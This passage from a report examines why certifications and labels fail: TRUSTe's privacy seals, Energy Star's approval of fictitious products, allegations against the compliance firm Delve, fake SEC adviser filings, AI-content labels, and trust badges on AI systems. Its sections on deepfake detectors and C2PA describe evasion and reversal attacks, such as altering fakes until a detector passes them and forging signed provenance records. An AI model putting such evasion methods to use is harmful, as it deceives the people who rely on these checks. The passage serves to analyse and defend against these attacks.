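Edelman attributes the pattern to adverse selection, in which less trustworthy firms are more eager to apply. Microsoft gained little from a seal because people already knew the company, but an unknown site that wanted visitors' email addresses could gain much more. In its marketing, TRUSTe quoted a property website that credited the seal with an increase in registrations. Eagerness alone would not get a dishonest firm a seal if the certifier examined every applicant the way an independent grader examines every trading card.

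Edelman suggests that a seal can survive even when bad sites benefit from it, because users are slow to learn that it has become unreliable. Reputable early members give the seal a good name, which later applicants exploit. Old membership lists fit this account. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison, because Edelman had no data on sites' behavior in earlier years and assumed it matched their later behavior.

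### TRUSTe's defence and a stricter rival

When Edelman released a draft, TRUSTe (2006) rejected its conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something before it received the seal. It also argued that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred toward calling sites untrustworthy. Edelman had named four bad sites on TRUSTe's member list. According to TRUSTe, two had since left the programme, and a third had never been certified but was listed because of a database error. The fourth, the tracking software maker Webhancer, was still certified and would have to submit its software to a new, separate programme.

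Edelman reports in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the two sites that left had behaved badly the whole time they held their seals, at least 8 months for one and at least 13 for the other. Some of the wrongly listed sites had stayed on the list for 17 months or longer.

TRUSTe's point about required changes deserves more weight than it received. If a site improves its privacy practices to earn a seal, its users benefit even if the site is still worse than average, and Edelman's comparison does not measure that benefit. The rejection figure is less reassuring. Of every 100 applicants, 88 obtained the seal, and if 3.4% of sealed sites were untrustworthy, as in January 2006, that is about three sites. Even if all 12 rejected applicants were also untrustworthy, three of the 15 untrustworthy applicants received seals, a false-pass rate of 20%. The true rate was probably much higher,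 since some of the 12 were presumably honest firms that disliked the process.

Much of the disagreement was about what the seal covered. TRUSTe required sites to disclose how they used personal data and to offer users a choice. Its website programme did not limit how many emails a site could send or forbid bundling advertising software with downloads. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts and reserved the right to share users' addresses. A test address given to it received 485 emails a week. TRUSTe could give a site like this a false pass without misapplying its written rules. Edelman used SiteAdvisor's tests anyway because users seemed to read the seal as a general sign of good business practice.

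BBBOnLine, a rival to TRUSTe, was run by the Better Business Bureau, a network of non-profit business associations. Its privacy seal had about three dozen rules, and applicants also had to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. TRUSTe tended to rely on applicants' self-assessments. Only three of the 287 BBBOnLine sites in the sample were untrustworthy, while about seven would be expected at the average rate. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and none of Edelman's regression estimates for BBBOnLine was statistically significant. The data therefore suggest, but do not establish, that a stricter check kept bad sites out.

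BBBOnLine's stricter privacy check was also slow, with a backlog of applicants and only 631 certificates reported in total. BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. The Better Business Bureau also offered a reliability seal. It examined that seal's roughly fifty thousand members less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than holders of the privacy seal.

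### Certifiers earn money from approvals

TRUSTe charged the sites it certified up to $7,999 a year and earned nothing from those it rejected. This conflict of interest in client-paid certification gives a certifier a reason to keep its standards low and overlook problems among existing customers. The platform in Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's model has a similar incentive.

TRUSTe's enforcement record is consistent with this incentive. According to Edelman, it had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onward and concluded that none required a member to change its practices. In 2004, it investigated one member, Gratis Internet, and cleared it. TRUSTe pointed out that it later expelled Gratis publicly, before New York's attorney general sued the company. The lawsuit revealed that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users in violation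 of its own privacy policy.

Client payment cannot be the whole explanation, because BBBOnLine also charged its clients, up to $7,000 a year. Edelman says the Better Business Bureau resisted the temptation to be lenient with paying clients because of its long tradition of self-regulation. Competition may matter more than any single certifier's integrity. When applicants can choose their certifier, a strict one loses business to a lenient one unless buyers can tell the two seals apart. In this market, the stricter programme closed and the more lenient one survived. A later randomised trial in Gujarat, India, showed that auditors report differently when the firms they inspect no longer choose and pay them.

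A certifier might behave differently if it had to pay for its mistakes. In their terms, TRUSTe told users not to rely on its certifications and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. Edelman proposed that certifiers be liable for negligent certifications and that regulators require them to publish the complaints they receive. AIUC has voluntarily taken on some of this financial risk by insuring the agents it certifies.

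### TRUSTe skipped some of its yearly reviews

A seal can also be accurate when issued and become wrong later. TRUSTe told the public that it recertified every company annually. In November 2014, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. If TRUSTe's membership stayed near its January 2006 level of 1,554, that was roughly one in ten of the reviews due. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became for-profit in 2008.

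TRUSTe settled the case for $200,000. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, forbids the company from misrepresenting its certification process and requires it to keep more detailed records of its work under the children's privacy law. The settlement is not a court finding, and even by the FTC's account TRUSTe may have carried out most of the promised reviews. But shoppers could not tell a site TRUSTe had reviewed last month from one it had not checked for two years, because both displayed the same seal. The FTC said it was interested in the case because seals "are persuasive to consumers", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

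### Energy Star approved a petrol-powered alarm clock

Checks can fail even when the certifier has no profit motive. In 2010, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy jointly ran Energy Star, a US government label for energy-efficient products. That year the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, published the results of an undercover test in *Energy Star Program* (2010).

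The investigators invented four manufacturers, each with a website, a rented mailbox and a mobile phone. Energy Star accepted all four as partners within two weeks without phoning them or visiting their addresses. The fake firms then submitted 20 products that did not exist. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two, and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

One approved product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. The energy figures on the form were plausible enough to pass the automated system, and EPA officials conceded that probably nobody had read the description. The system approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. When a dehumidifier's claimed efficiency beat the best approved product by 20%, Energy Star asked about it but accepted an email from the fake manufacturer confirming the number.

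Only four of the 20 products required independent verification. The results differ sharply:

| Products | Approved | Rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No independent verification required | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Independent verification required | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The requirement worked when Energy Star checked a claim with the testing institute. The investigators claimed that a designated institute had examined their ventilating fan. Energy Star's reviewers asked the institute, learned that it had not, and rejected the fan. For a room air cleaner, the investigators left the space for a safety laboratory's file number blank. When Energy Star asked whether the product met the laboratory's standard, they replied by email that it did. Energy Star approved it, although the picture on the manufacturer's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached.

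These numbers don't measure how many real Energy Star products were fraudulent. GAO chose its products to probe for weaknesses, and most actual applicants were established manufacturers with reputations to protect. GAO also did not test the controls that operated after approval. Some products were tested once they were on sale, and manufacturers checked each other's. For example, competitors' complaints about LG refrigerators began a dispute that led the Department of Energy to order the label off some models, though LG contested the testing methods in court. Rivals can buy a popular refrigerator and measure its electricity use, but they have less reason to examine an obscure brand, where a dishonest firm would be more likely to hide.

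Soon afterwards, in 2011, the programme began requiring new products to be approved by a certification body that the EPA recognises, as ACHR News' *EPA Names AHRI an Energy Star Certifier* (2011) reported. According to EPA's *Third-Party Certification*, products must now also be tested in a recognised laboratory before they can carry the label. Certification bodies retest products every year, including at least 10% of models in categories such as boilers and ceiling fans. According to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing by Product Category*, the agency can nominate up to half of the models to be retested, and the certification bodies must choose the rest at random. Manufacturers therefore cannot know in advance which of their products will be retested.

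### The allegations against Delve

Documents can also mislead even when an auditor examines them. In a SOC 2 report, a licensed accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. Business customers in the US commonly demand one from software suppliers, and some auditors now combine it with certification of AI agents. Companies must gather a lot of evidence for the audit, so start-ups sell software to speed up the preparation. One start-up, Delve, raised $32 million in 2025 and promised to get companies ready in days instead of months.

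In March 2026 an anonymous writer who reported working for one of Delve's clients accused the company of faking much of this evidence. The article, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), drew on audit reports exposed through a publicly accessible spreadsheet and on several clients' experience of the software. It alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions, that audit firms signed the reports without checking independently, and that Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place. Clients could supposedly publish a "trust page" listing their security measures when they first logged in, before doing any work. According to Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, DeepDelver examined 322 such pages and found the same SOC 2 controls on 321.

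Delve denies the allegations. It says the reports are similar because they use standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Nwatu, Delve's head of security and compliance, writes that an independent firm always performs the final audit and that customers can bring their own auditor. Delve also disputes DeepDelver's allegation that it steered most clients to a small group of audit firms, and describes the firms in its network as widely used, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

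Companies with similar software often need similar controls, so templates could well explain why many reports look alike. But if the allegations are true, templates would not explain minutes of meetings that never happened, or conclusions that somebody wrote before seeing any evidence. Corporate Compliance Insights stresses that the allegations are unproven, and no regulator or court appears to have ruled on them.

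DeepDelver reports that the writer's own company adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them, and that it won customers with the help of a trust page listing a penetration test (a simulated attack by security specialists) that never took place. Nobody there seems to have set out to defraud anyone. The company wanted a certificate quickly, and the easiest way to get one was to accept statements that somebody else had written. Adverse selection requires applicants who are worse than average to begin with, but if DeepDelver is right, careless certification can also lead fairly ordinary applicants to mislead their customers.

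Days after the allegations appeared, attention turned to LiteLLM, a software project that helps developers connect their programs to many AI models, because malware had got into it. LiteLLM had obtained its security certifications through Delve, but this does not show that Delve's work contributed to the attack. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) points out that such certifications are meant to show strong security policies and do not automatically keep malware out. A SOC 2 audit should cover a company's policies on the outside software it uses, but malicious code can still get in.

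A customer would therefore have been wrong to take the certificate as a promise that LiteLLM was free of malware, even if the audit had been flawless. The security adviser Jeff Brown told IANS that the more demanding kind of SOC 2 report is a statement that particular controls worked during a limited period, not a guarantee of security.

Whether or not Delve did anything wrong, an audit firm that gets many clients through one software company may hesitate to reject the evidence that the software produces. KPMG, which has an interest as a competing auditor, warns buyers to consider whether such ties compromise an auditor's independence. The American accountants' professional body, the AICPA, has since issued guidance for the peer reviewers who inspect audit firms' work, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Peer review may catch an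 auditor who approves everything, but usually after customers have relied on the reports.

### Fake advisers used a government filing as proof of approval

Two of GAO's fake manufacturers received enquiries from real companies that had found them in Energy Star's list of partners. A manufacturer could join that list just by signing an agreement, before any of its products were approved. The prospective buyers had mistaken registration for approval, and fraudsters appear to have exploited the same mistake in finance.

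In the United States, an investment adviser that serves only private funds, such as hedge funds, can be exempt from registering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It must still file parts of Form ADV, which anyone can look up in a public database. The SEC does not evaluate the abilities or qualifications of these "exempt reporting advisers", and they may not advise individual investors directly.

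On 27 August 2026 the SEC sued 38 supposed investment advisers. Its *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026) alleges that they listed Colorado offices where they had no presence, and phone numbers that were disconnected or belonged to unrelated businesses. The defendants also claimed that one of two accounting firms had audited their funds, but neither firm appears in any federal or state register. They allegedly failed to produce supporting records when the SEC asked for them.

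Some of the websites promoting these firms displayed fake certificates of SEC registration. The SEC does not issue certificates to advisers, but these carried the real file numbers that the firms had received when they submitted their forms. An investor who looked up a firm could therefore have found a matching entry on a government website. That entry could have made the fraud more convincing to anyone who did not know that "exempt reporting adviser" meant the firm was not registered.

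Investment Executive's *Scammers use false SEC filings to dupe investors* notes that none of the claims against the 38 firms has been proven. But courts have entered judgments in similar cases. In June 2026, a court ruled against one purported adviser by default because the firm had not contested the case, according to the SEC's *AI Financial Education Foundation Ltd* (2026). That lawsuit was one of six from November 2025, which Simpson Thacher's *SEC Charges Six Firms Impersonating as Investment Advisers* (2026) links to an alleged scheme to inflate share prices and then sell. The SEC's *Wisdom Capital Management Group Ltd* (2026) reports that in August another court ordered a firm to pay over $1.1 million for misrepresentations in its form.

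According to *SEC sues eight fake advisor firms over $37m rotating crypto scheme* (Romero, 2026), in November 2026 the SEC accused eight more entities of using a series of fake advisory firms and cryptocurrency platforms to take at least $37 million from over 1,500 investors, an average of roughly $25,000 each. It is unknown how much of any such loss resulted from false filings, since victims may also have trusted a friendly stranger in a group chat or a professional-looking website.

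The SEC never claimed to have audited these firms, so better auditing would not solve this problem. It has removed the 38 firms' filings from its website and warned investors about the tactic. A few basic checks before publication would probably help more. If the SEC's allegations are correct, a phone call like the one that precedes an Extended Validation certificate would have exposed some of the 38 firms. But such checks would also give investors better reason to treat an entry in the database as a sign of approval, which would help any fraudster who passed them.

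## Do detectors and AI-content labels make the fakes they miss more believable?

When officials check the entries in a public database, people have more reason to believe all of them, including any fraudulent ones the officials miss. Labels on AI-generated content could have the same effect. If a platform labels most AI-generated pictures, users have some reason to take an unlabelled picture for a real photograph, even when it is a fake the platform missed. The EU, China and California have all passed laws requiring AI companies to mark what their systems generate, and the EU hopes this will limit disinformation. But a label only shows how a picture was made, not whether the claim printed beside it is true.

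### Three ways to mark content, and how each goes wrong

Signed provenance data is a record of where a file came from. Under C2PA, an industry standard that Microsoft helped to found, a camera or AI tool records how it made the file. It also computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and signs the record cryptographically. Software that later opens the file checks the signature, checks that the signer is on a list of trusted signers, and recomputes the hash, which no longer matches if anyone has changed the file. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), points out that a valid record proves only that the signer made certain statements about the file and that nobody has altered it since, not that the content is true.

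A watermark is part of the content itself. The AI tool slightly changes the pixels or sound in a pattern that people don't notice but a decoder can recognise, often even after somebody has cropped or compressed the file.

A detector is a model trained to tell generated content from real recordings. Unlike the other two methods, it doesn't need cooperation from whoever made the content, so it can sometimes catch fakes from open-source generators that add no marks, but its answer is an estimate. Young and colleagues guess that Microsoft's own detectors are about 95% accurate on pictures and video that come from known generators and haven't been altered to escape detection. They report that off-the-shelf detectors do much worse on difficult tests.

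All three methods can miss a fake, and all three can make a real picture look like one.

| Method | How a fake escapes | How a real picture comes to look fake |
|---|---|---|
| Signed provenance data | Somebody removes the record, for instance by taking a screenshot | An AI tool makes a trivial edit and truthfully records it |
| Watermark | The generator never added one, or a skilled attacker erases it | Somebody forges one, or a trivial AI edit adds one |
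| Detector | The generator is unfamiliar, or somebody altered the fake to fool the detector | The detector mistakes an ordinary photograph for a generated one |

California's law requires marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" to the extent feasible. Young and colleagues respond that sophisticated attackers can remove even the best invisible watermarks, and that novices can remove visible ones.

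Most large social networks ask users to disclose realistic AI-generated content when they upload it, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026). Deceivers are less likely to comply than honest users, so the unlabelled AI pictures will be disproportionately deceptive. False alarms cause trouble too, and Meta hurriedly changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI Info" after users complained that it had appeared on pictures they considered their own work.

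### Warnings on some false headlines help the others

A missing warning can mean that nobody has checked an item, or that somebody checked it and found nothing wrong. People who assume the latter will trust unlabelled items more because other items carry warnings. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues named this effect and tested it on political headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020).

In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans judged 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, six of the twelve false headlines carried the notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook was using at the time. Participants who saw no notices gave false headlines an average accuracy rating of 0.220 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those who saw notices gave an average of 0.187 to the false headlines that carried one and 0.229 to the false headlines that didn't. Both differences were small,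 perhaps because many people overlooked the notice.

The second experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp across the picture, which was harder to miss. The 1,568 participants, all willing to share political content online, said whether they would consider sharing each headline. One group saw no stamps. The second group saw "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines, and the third group also saw "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true ones.

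| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, without stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, with stamp | – | – | 46.0% |

Willingness to share the fakes without a stamp rose by about six percentage points. It fell by about fourteen points for the stamped fakes, which were three times as numerous, so the stamps still did more good than harm. In the break-even model, a missed fake corresponds to a deceiver with a badge, and *f0* is 29.8%, *f1* is 36.2% and *f2* is 16.1%. On these numbers, the stamps reduce the sharing of false headlines as long as fact-checkers miss fewer than 68% of them.

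Pennycook and colleagues warn that the stamps would backfire if fact-checkers caught fewer than about a third of false headlines. The weaker effects in the first experiment put the threshold nearer a quarter. They think real platforms could easily fall short, because inventing a story is much quicker than checking one. Facebook once needed more than three days to attach its notice after fact-checkers had disputed a story, and in the meantime the warnings on other stories would have made that one more believable. The threshold isn't fixed, though, because people who know that fact-checkers reach few headlines should read less into a missing stamp.

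It made sense for participants in the group with only "FALSE" stamps to trust the unstamped headlines more, because 16 of those 20 headlines were true, compared with half of all headlines. This makes the effect hard to remove by educating people. A sensible reader trusts content without a warning more as the checking improves, which makes the few remaining fakes more believable.

Stamping true headlines as well removed the effect. Only 16% of participants then thought somebody had verified the unstamped headlines, down from 38%, and people became slightly less willing to share unstamped fakes than with no stamps at all. But willingness to share unstamped true headlines fell more, from 40.9% to 35.2%. A small newspaper would lose readers this way if no fact-checker had reached its accurate story, much as an honest shop may lose customers when it lacks a familiar seal.

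These experiments measured what people said they would share, not what they actually shared. In the second experiment, the researchers also told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, which a real platform could rarely claim.

### Labels on AI pictures and the fakes without them

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested whether something similar happens when a label only identifies a picture as AI-generated. In April 2025 they showed 24 social-media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU and asked whether they believed each claim. Half the claims were true, and AI-generated pictures accompanied half of the true posts and half of the false ones. For example, a true post about Lady Gaga's role in a television series had an AI-generated picture, and a false post about an unknown species at Chernobyl had a real photograph.

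A control group saw no labels. A second group saw an "AI-Generated" label on all twelve AI pictures and on nothing else. A third group saw the label on only eight of the AI pictures and also on four human-made ones, so one in three labels was wrong.

The researchers had considered that labels might make people think harder about every post, or think harder about the labelled posts, or that people might simply treat the labels as a verdict on the claim. The results fit the last of these best. The changes below, calculated from the coefficients of the paper's statistical model, compare both groups that saw labels with the control group for a typical participant and post.

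| Post | Change in the share of people judging it correctly |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated picture | Up about 3 percentage points |
| True claim, AI-generated picture | Down about 5 points |
| False claim, human-made picture | Down about 3 points |
| True claim, human-made picture | No reliable change |

The labels helped people reject false claims with AI pictures, but only slightly. People rejected 84.9% of these claims when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. The labels also led people to doubt more true claims with AI pictures and believe more false claims with real photographs.

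To summarise the overall effect, Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured sensitivity, which is how well somebody tells true claims from false ones, regardless of how trusting they are in general. The formula is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*), where *H* is the share of true claims a person accepts, *FA* is the share of false claims they accept, and *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Somebody who accepts true and false claims equally often scores 0.

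Average sensitivity was 0.47 in the control group and 0.41 in the groups with labels. At those levels, a person who accepts half of all true claims would accept 32% of false claims without labels and 34% with them. The drop is less than a tenth of the standard deviation between participants and barely reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.046). This is weak evidence that labels made people worse at judging claims overall, but better evidence that they didn't make people noticeably better, which was their purpose.

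The overall result also depends on the mix of posts, which the researchers chose. The labels lowered belief in false claims with AI pictures about as much as they raised belief in false claims with human-made ones. Labels like these would therefore reduce overall belief in false posts only where more than about half of those posts used AI pictures. They would increase it in a feed full of old photographs with misleading captions.

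It is unclear why false claims with real photographs became more believable. People may have assumed that the platform would label anything false, which would combine an implied truth effect with over-reading. Or the labels may have drawn their attention to AI and away from older kinds of deception. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found no such side effect when they tested AI labels on text headlines, so it may be specific to images.

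The experiment provides less evidence about AI fakes that the labelling system misses. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to fall for them, but they don't compare those posts with the same posts in the control group. In their model, the labels' benefit for false claims with AI pictures almost vanished in the group with faulty labels. Participants there may have trusted the labels fully, rejecting labelled fakes more often and believing unlabelled ones more often. If they rejected labelled fakes as often as people with perfect labels did, about 24% of them would have believed a missed fake, compared with 16% in the control group. But they may instead have noticed that the labels were unreliable and ignored them, in which case the labels would not have made the missed fakes more believable.

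Participants weren't good at noticing missing labels, however. Afterwards, 72% of the people with faulty labels thought they had seen unlabelled AI pictures, but so did 67% of the people whose labels were all correct. Users who can't tell a reliable labelling system from one that is wrong a third of the time are unlikely to trust either the right amount. Three-quarters of those who had seen labels still wanted them on real platforms.

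The setting was also artificial. The researchers asked people to look for false claims, which may have made them more careful than they are when scrolling. They also created the true posts with AI pictures by rewording false posts. Few news organisations now illustrate real events with realistic AI pictures, so the largest side effect in the table may matter little until more do.

### Labels sometimes do nothing, or the opposite

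A label's effect seems to depend on what people think AI involvement implies. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment with over 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policy were equally persuasive whether a label attributed them to AI or to a human expert, even though most participants believed the labels. This makes sense, because an argument for letting colleges pay student athletes is equally sound whoever wrote it, whereas a photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera was there.

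In an experiment in China, people rated accurate AI-written posts as clearly more credible than misleading ones when the posts had no label, but rated the two about the same when they were labeled as AI-generated. The 433 participants rated eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, four accurate and four misleading. GPT-4 had written all of them, but only some, chosen at random, carried a red notice saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised that of misleading posts by about 0.7.

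AI labels on text would be worse than useless if that result held generally, but it may not. Eight posts on two topics are a small sample of misinformation, and the effect varied between the topics. The researchers deliberately picked misleading posts that had scored poorly in a pretest, so the scores had plenty of room to rise. They suggest that Chinese readers see AI as objective, but they tested nobody outside China. Readers might also have taken "detected" to mean that somebody had examined the post. The safest conclusion is that a platform can't assume people will treat an AI label as a warning.

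### When a detector clears a fake

In all these experiments, the fakes that became more believable were ones without a warning. None of the experiments showed people a fake that a detector had explicitly declared genuine, which would be closer to a false pass and might well be more persuasive. Young and colleagues argue that it would be, because people become more confident in a detector's answers as it improves, which makes its remaining mistakes "the most trusted and, therefore, the most devastating". They did not test this on users.

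As in the break-even model, a detector that misses few enough fakes reduces deception overall, even if each fake it misses becomes much more convincing. So although the argument is plausible, it doesn't follow that a better detector does more harm.

Attackers can make a detector miss many more fakes by altering them. Young and colleagues cite research in which deliberate alterations cut the share of deepfakes that some detectors caught to below 70%, and in some cases below 30%. The same detector could therefore protect people from casual fakes while helping the most determined deceivers, who can keep adjusting a fake until it passes. Average accuracy hides this, because the fakes that matter most, such as one released just before an election, probably come from people willing to make that effort.

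When Microsoft researchers trained a detector on pictures altered to deceive it, the success rate of one kind of attack fell from 41% to 2%. They also advise giving detectors only to trusted partners, limiting how often each partner can use them, and returning a verdict without a confidence score, because an attacker could use the score as a guide. These limits make detectors harder to defeat, but also unavailable to most people who might want to check a suspicious video.

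### Reversal attacks and the case for showing less

Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attacks" for attempts to make a real picture look synthetic or a synthetic one look real. Some of these attacks don't require breaking a mark.

Someone who wants to discredit an authentic photograph that embarrasses a politician can use an AI tool to retouch an irrelevant corner. The tool will accurately record that AI modified the picture. If a website then reduces this record to the label "AI-generated", visitors will dismiss a picture whose relevant content is real. A better display would show the original and highlight the retouched corner, so that people could judge whether the edit mattered.

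The opposite attack strips the marks from an AI-generated picture and gives it a new signed record that falsely describes it as a camera photograph. The attacker needs a signing certificate that viewers' software trusts, perhaps a stolen one. If the owner has reported the theft, the software can reject the record. Otherwise, even a careful checker may display it, as Young and colleagues acknowledge. They consider records signed on personal computers and ordinary cameras particularly vulnerable, because the owner of a device can often tamper with its software and so put a valid signature on a false record.

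Because of these attacks, Young and colleagues recommend that public tools display only high-confidence results. They examined 60 combinations of results from a provenance record, a watermark and a fingerprint (a code for finding similar files in a database). Only 20 justified high confidence. In all 20, either the file carried a valid signed record that matched its contents, or a watermark led to a stored record that did. A watermark alone isn't enough, because someone may have changed the picture after the AI tool added the watermark. They would leave weaker clues to forensic investigators, who know how such clues can mislead.

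This advice follows from how people responded to labels in the experiments. If they treat a label as a verdict, a tool that is often unsure should usually show no label. But the recommendation favours C2PA, in which Microsoft has an interest, and the report leaves user testing of the displays to later work. High confidence also covers only who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it, but the experiments suggest that many people will take it to mean that the content is true.

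Most files currently carry no provenance record, so a missing one means almost nothing. Young and colleagues expect this to change as more cameras and news organisations adopt the standard, and people may then start to doubt any picture without a record. Pennycook and colleagues saw a small version of this when "TRUE" stamps made people less willing to share accurate headlines that lacked one. If a witness films an atrocity on an old phone, the footage will have no signed record, and those responsible could use that to dismiss it as fake.

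## How do people and AI agents react to a badge on an AI system?

A badge on an AI system is a claim about work the system hasn't done yet, unlike a label on a picture, which describes one file. People often have to decide whether to use a diagnostic tool or an automated investment adviser before seeing it perform, so they may have little besides the badge to judge it by. Most experiments on such badges test whether people trust a system more when it has one, and usually they do. Only a handful bear on the harder question of whether people then rely more on good systems and less on bad ones.

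### Labels usually raise trust, though not always

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland. Each chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendation, and rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss mark for digital services, and rated the same two systems again, knowing that both had the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones.

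However, no comparison group rated the systems twice without a label. People who answer the same question again just after reading about a label can guess which answer the researchers expect, and some of the nine points may come from that.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by showing a label to only some of their participants. People imagined applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional AI system that screens applications, and rated its competence on a seven-point scale. The label raised the average rating by about one point among the 128 participants in the first experiment and by about two among the 232 in the second. Most of these volunteers were young, and the researchers had found them through social media and direct messages. The third experiment used 846 people chosen to resemble the UK population, about half of whom judged a music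 recommender instead of MyJob. There the label added about 0.8 points, which is probably the most reliable of the three estimates, and it worked about equally well for both systems.

The second experiment also compared a simple label with one that added the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that an EU expert group had proposed. The longer label raised the competence rating by a further half point, although it contained no test results or other facts about how well MyJob chooses candidates. De Almeida and colleagues rightly conclude that detailed labels are better at building trust, but a dishonest vendor could copy out the seven requirements as easily as an honest one.

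Two other experiments found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which trust seals generally made no difference, although people trusted an AI system more if they trusted the institution behind its seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but they understood these seals least.

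In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it to let an online bank's adviser invest. For one group, the adviser was an AI system called FinBot with no quality mark. For a second, FinBot had a certificate from TÜV, the German testing agency best known for inspecting cars. A third group read that FinBot had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has some property for every possible input. Such a proof could guarantee that FinBot never recommends a risky portfolio to a cautious customer. The last group had a human adviser with a certificate.

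| Adviser | Average amount entrusted | Trust (1 to 5) | Felt understanding of the adviser (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no quality mark | €51,700 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| AI, certified | €54,500 | 3.06 | 3.16 |
| AI, formally verified | €56,000 | 3.04 | 3.30 |
| Human, certified | €59,700 | 3.27 | 3.25 |

Neither the amounts nor the trust ratings differed significantly between the three AI groups. The amounts varied so much from person to person that, with about 130 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of several thousand euros. However, people who had read about formal verification reported a better understanding of FinBot than people who had read nothing, even though few of them could have followed a formal proof.

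A label may have helped MyJob and not FinBot because labels raise trust only in systems that don't already seem trustworthy enough, an explanation Tausch and colleagues mention from earlier research. FinBot, a bank's adviser, may have seemed trustworthy enough without a label, while MyJob, a hiring algorithm, may not have. The wording that came with the labels may matter more. People who saw FinBot's TÜV certificate also read that it "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", while MyJob's label came with a statement that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. If the caveat explains the difference, adding one could do much to stop people from reading too much into a certificate, but it would also remove much of a vendor's reason to pay for one.

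### Extra trust helps only if the system deserves it

None of these experiments can show that a label benefits the people who rely on it, because MyJob and FinBot don't exist and nobody can say how much trust they deserve. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize research on AI systems that explain their decisions. They say researchers often use general trust ratings to judge whether trust is calibrated, without comparing those ratings to the system's performance.

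A little arithmetic shows what such ratings leave out. Suppose that a label adds *t* points of trust to any system that holds it, and that a share *a* of good systems and a share *b* of bad ones obtain it. The average lead in trust that good systems have over bad ones then changes by

*t* · (*a* − *b*).

If a label raises trust by nine points, as Scharowski and colleagues measured, a scheme that passes 90% of good systems and 10% of bad ones widens the good systems' lead in trust by 7.2 points. A scheme that passes 90% of both raises trust in almost every system without helping people tell good ones from bad. If bad systems obtain the label more often than good ones, as happened with TRUSTe's seal, the label makes people worse at telling them apart. Survey experiments can measure how much a label raises trust, but not how often good and bad systems obtain it, which depends on the certifier.

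Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, found that people followed labels that carried no information. 100 people from Germany and Austria judged pictures of imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Most of the products had a traffic-light label, and participants read that its colour showed how well the product met the EU group's seven criteria, but a computer had paired the labels with products at random. Participants' trust in the products and their intention to use them rose steadily from red to yellow to green. Advertising slogans had no such effect.

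The participants had no way to know that the colours were random, so a false green label would have convinced them as well as a true one. Those who rated their own AI skills more highly followed the labels more closely, trusting green products more and red ones less.

There are also signs that people read more into a label than it certifies. The Digital Trust Label has 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, but it doesn't measure accuracy, such as how often the AI is right. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people, some of whom noticed this gap and worried that the label alone could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, trust in the AI for medical diagnosis still went up.

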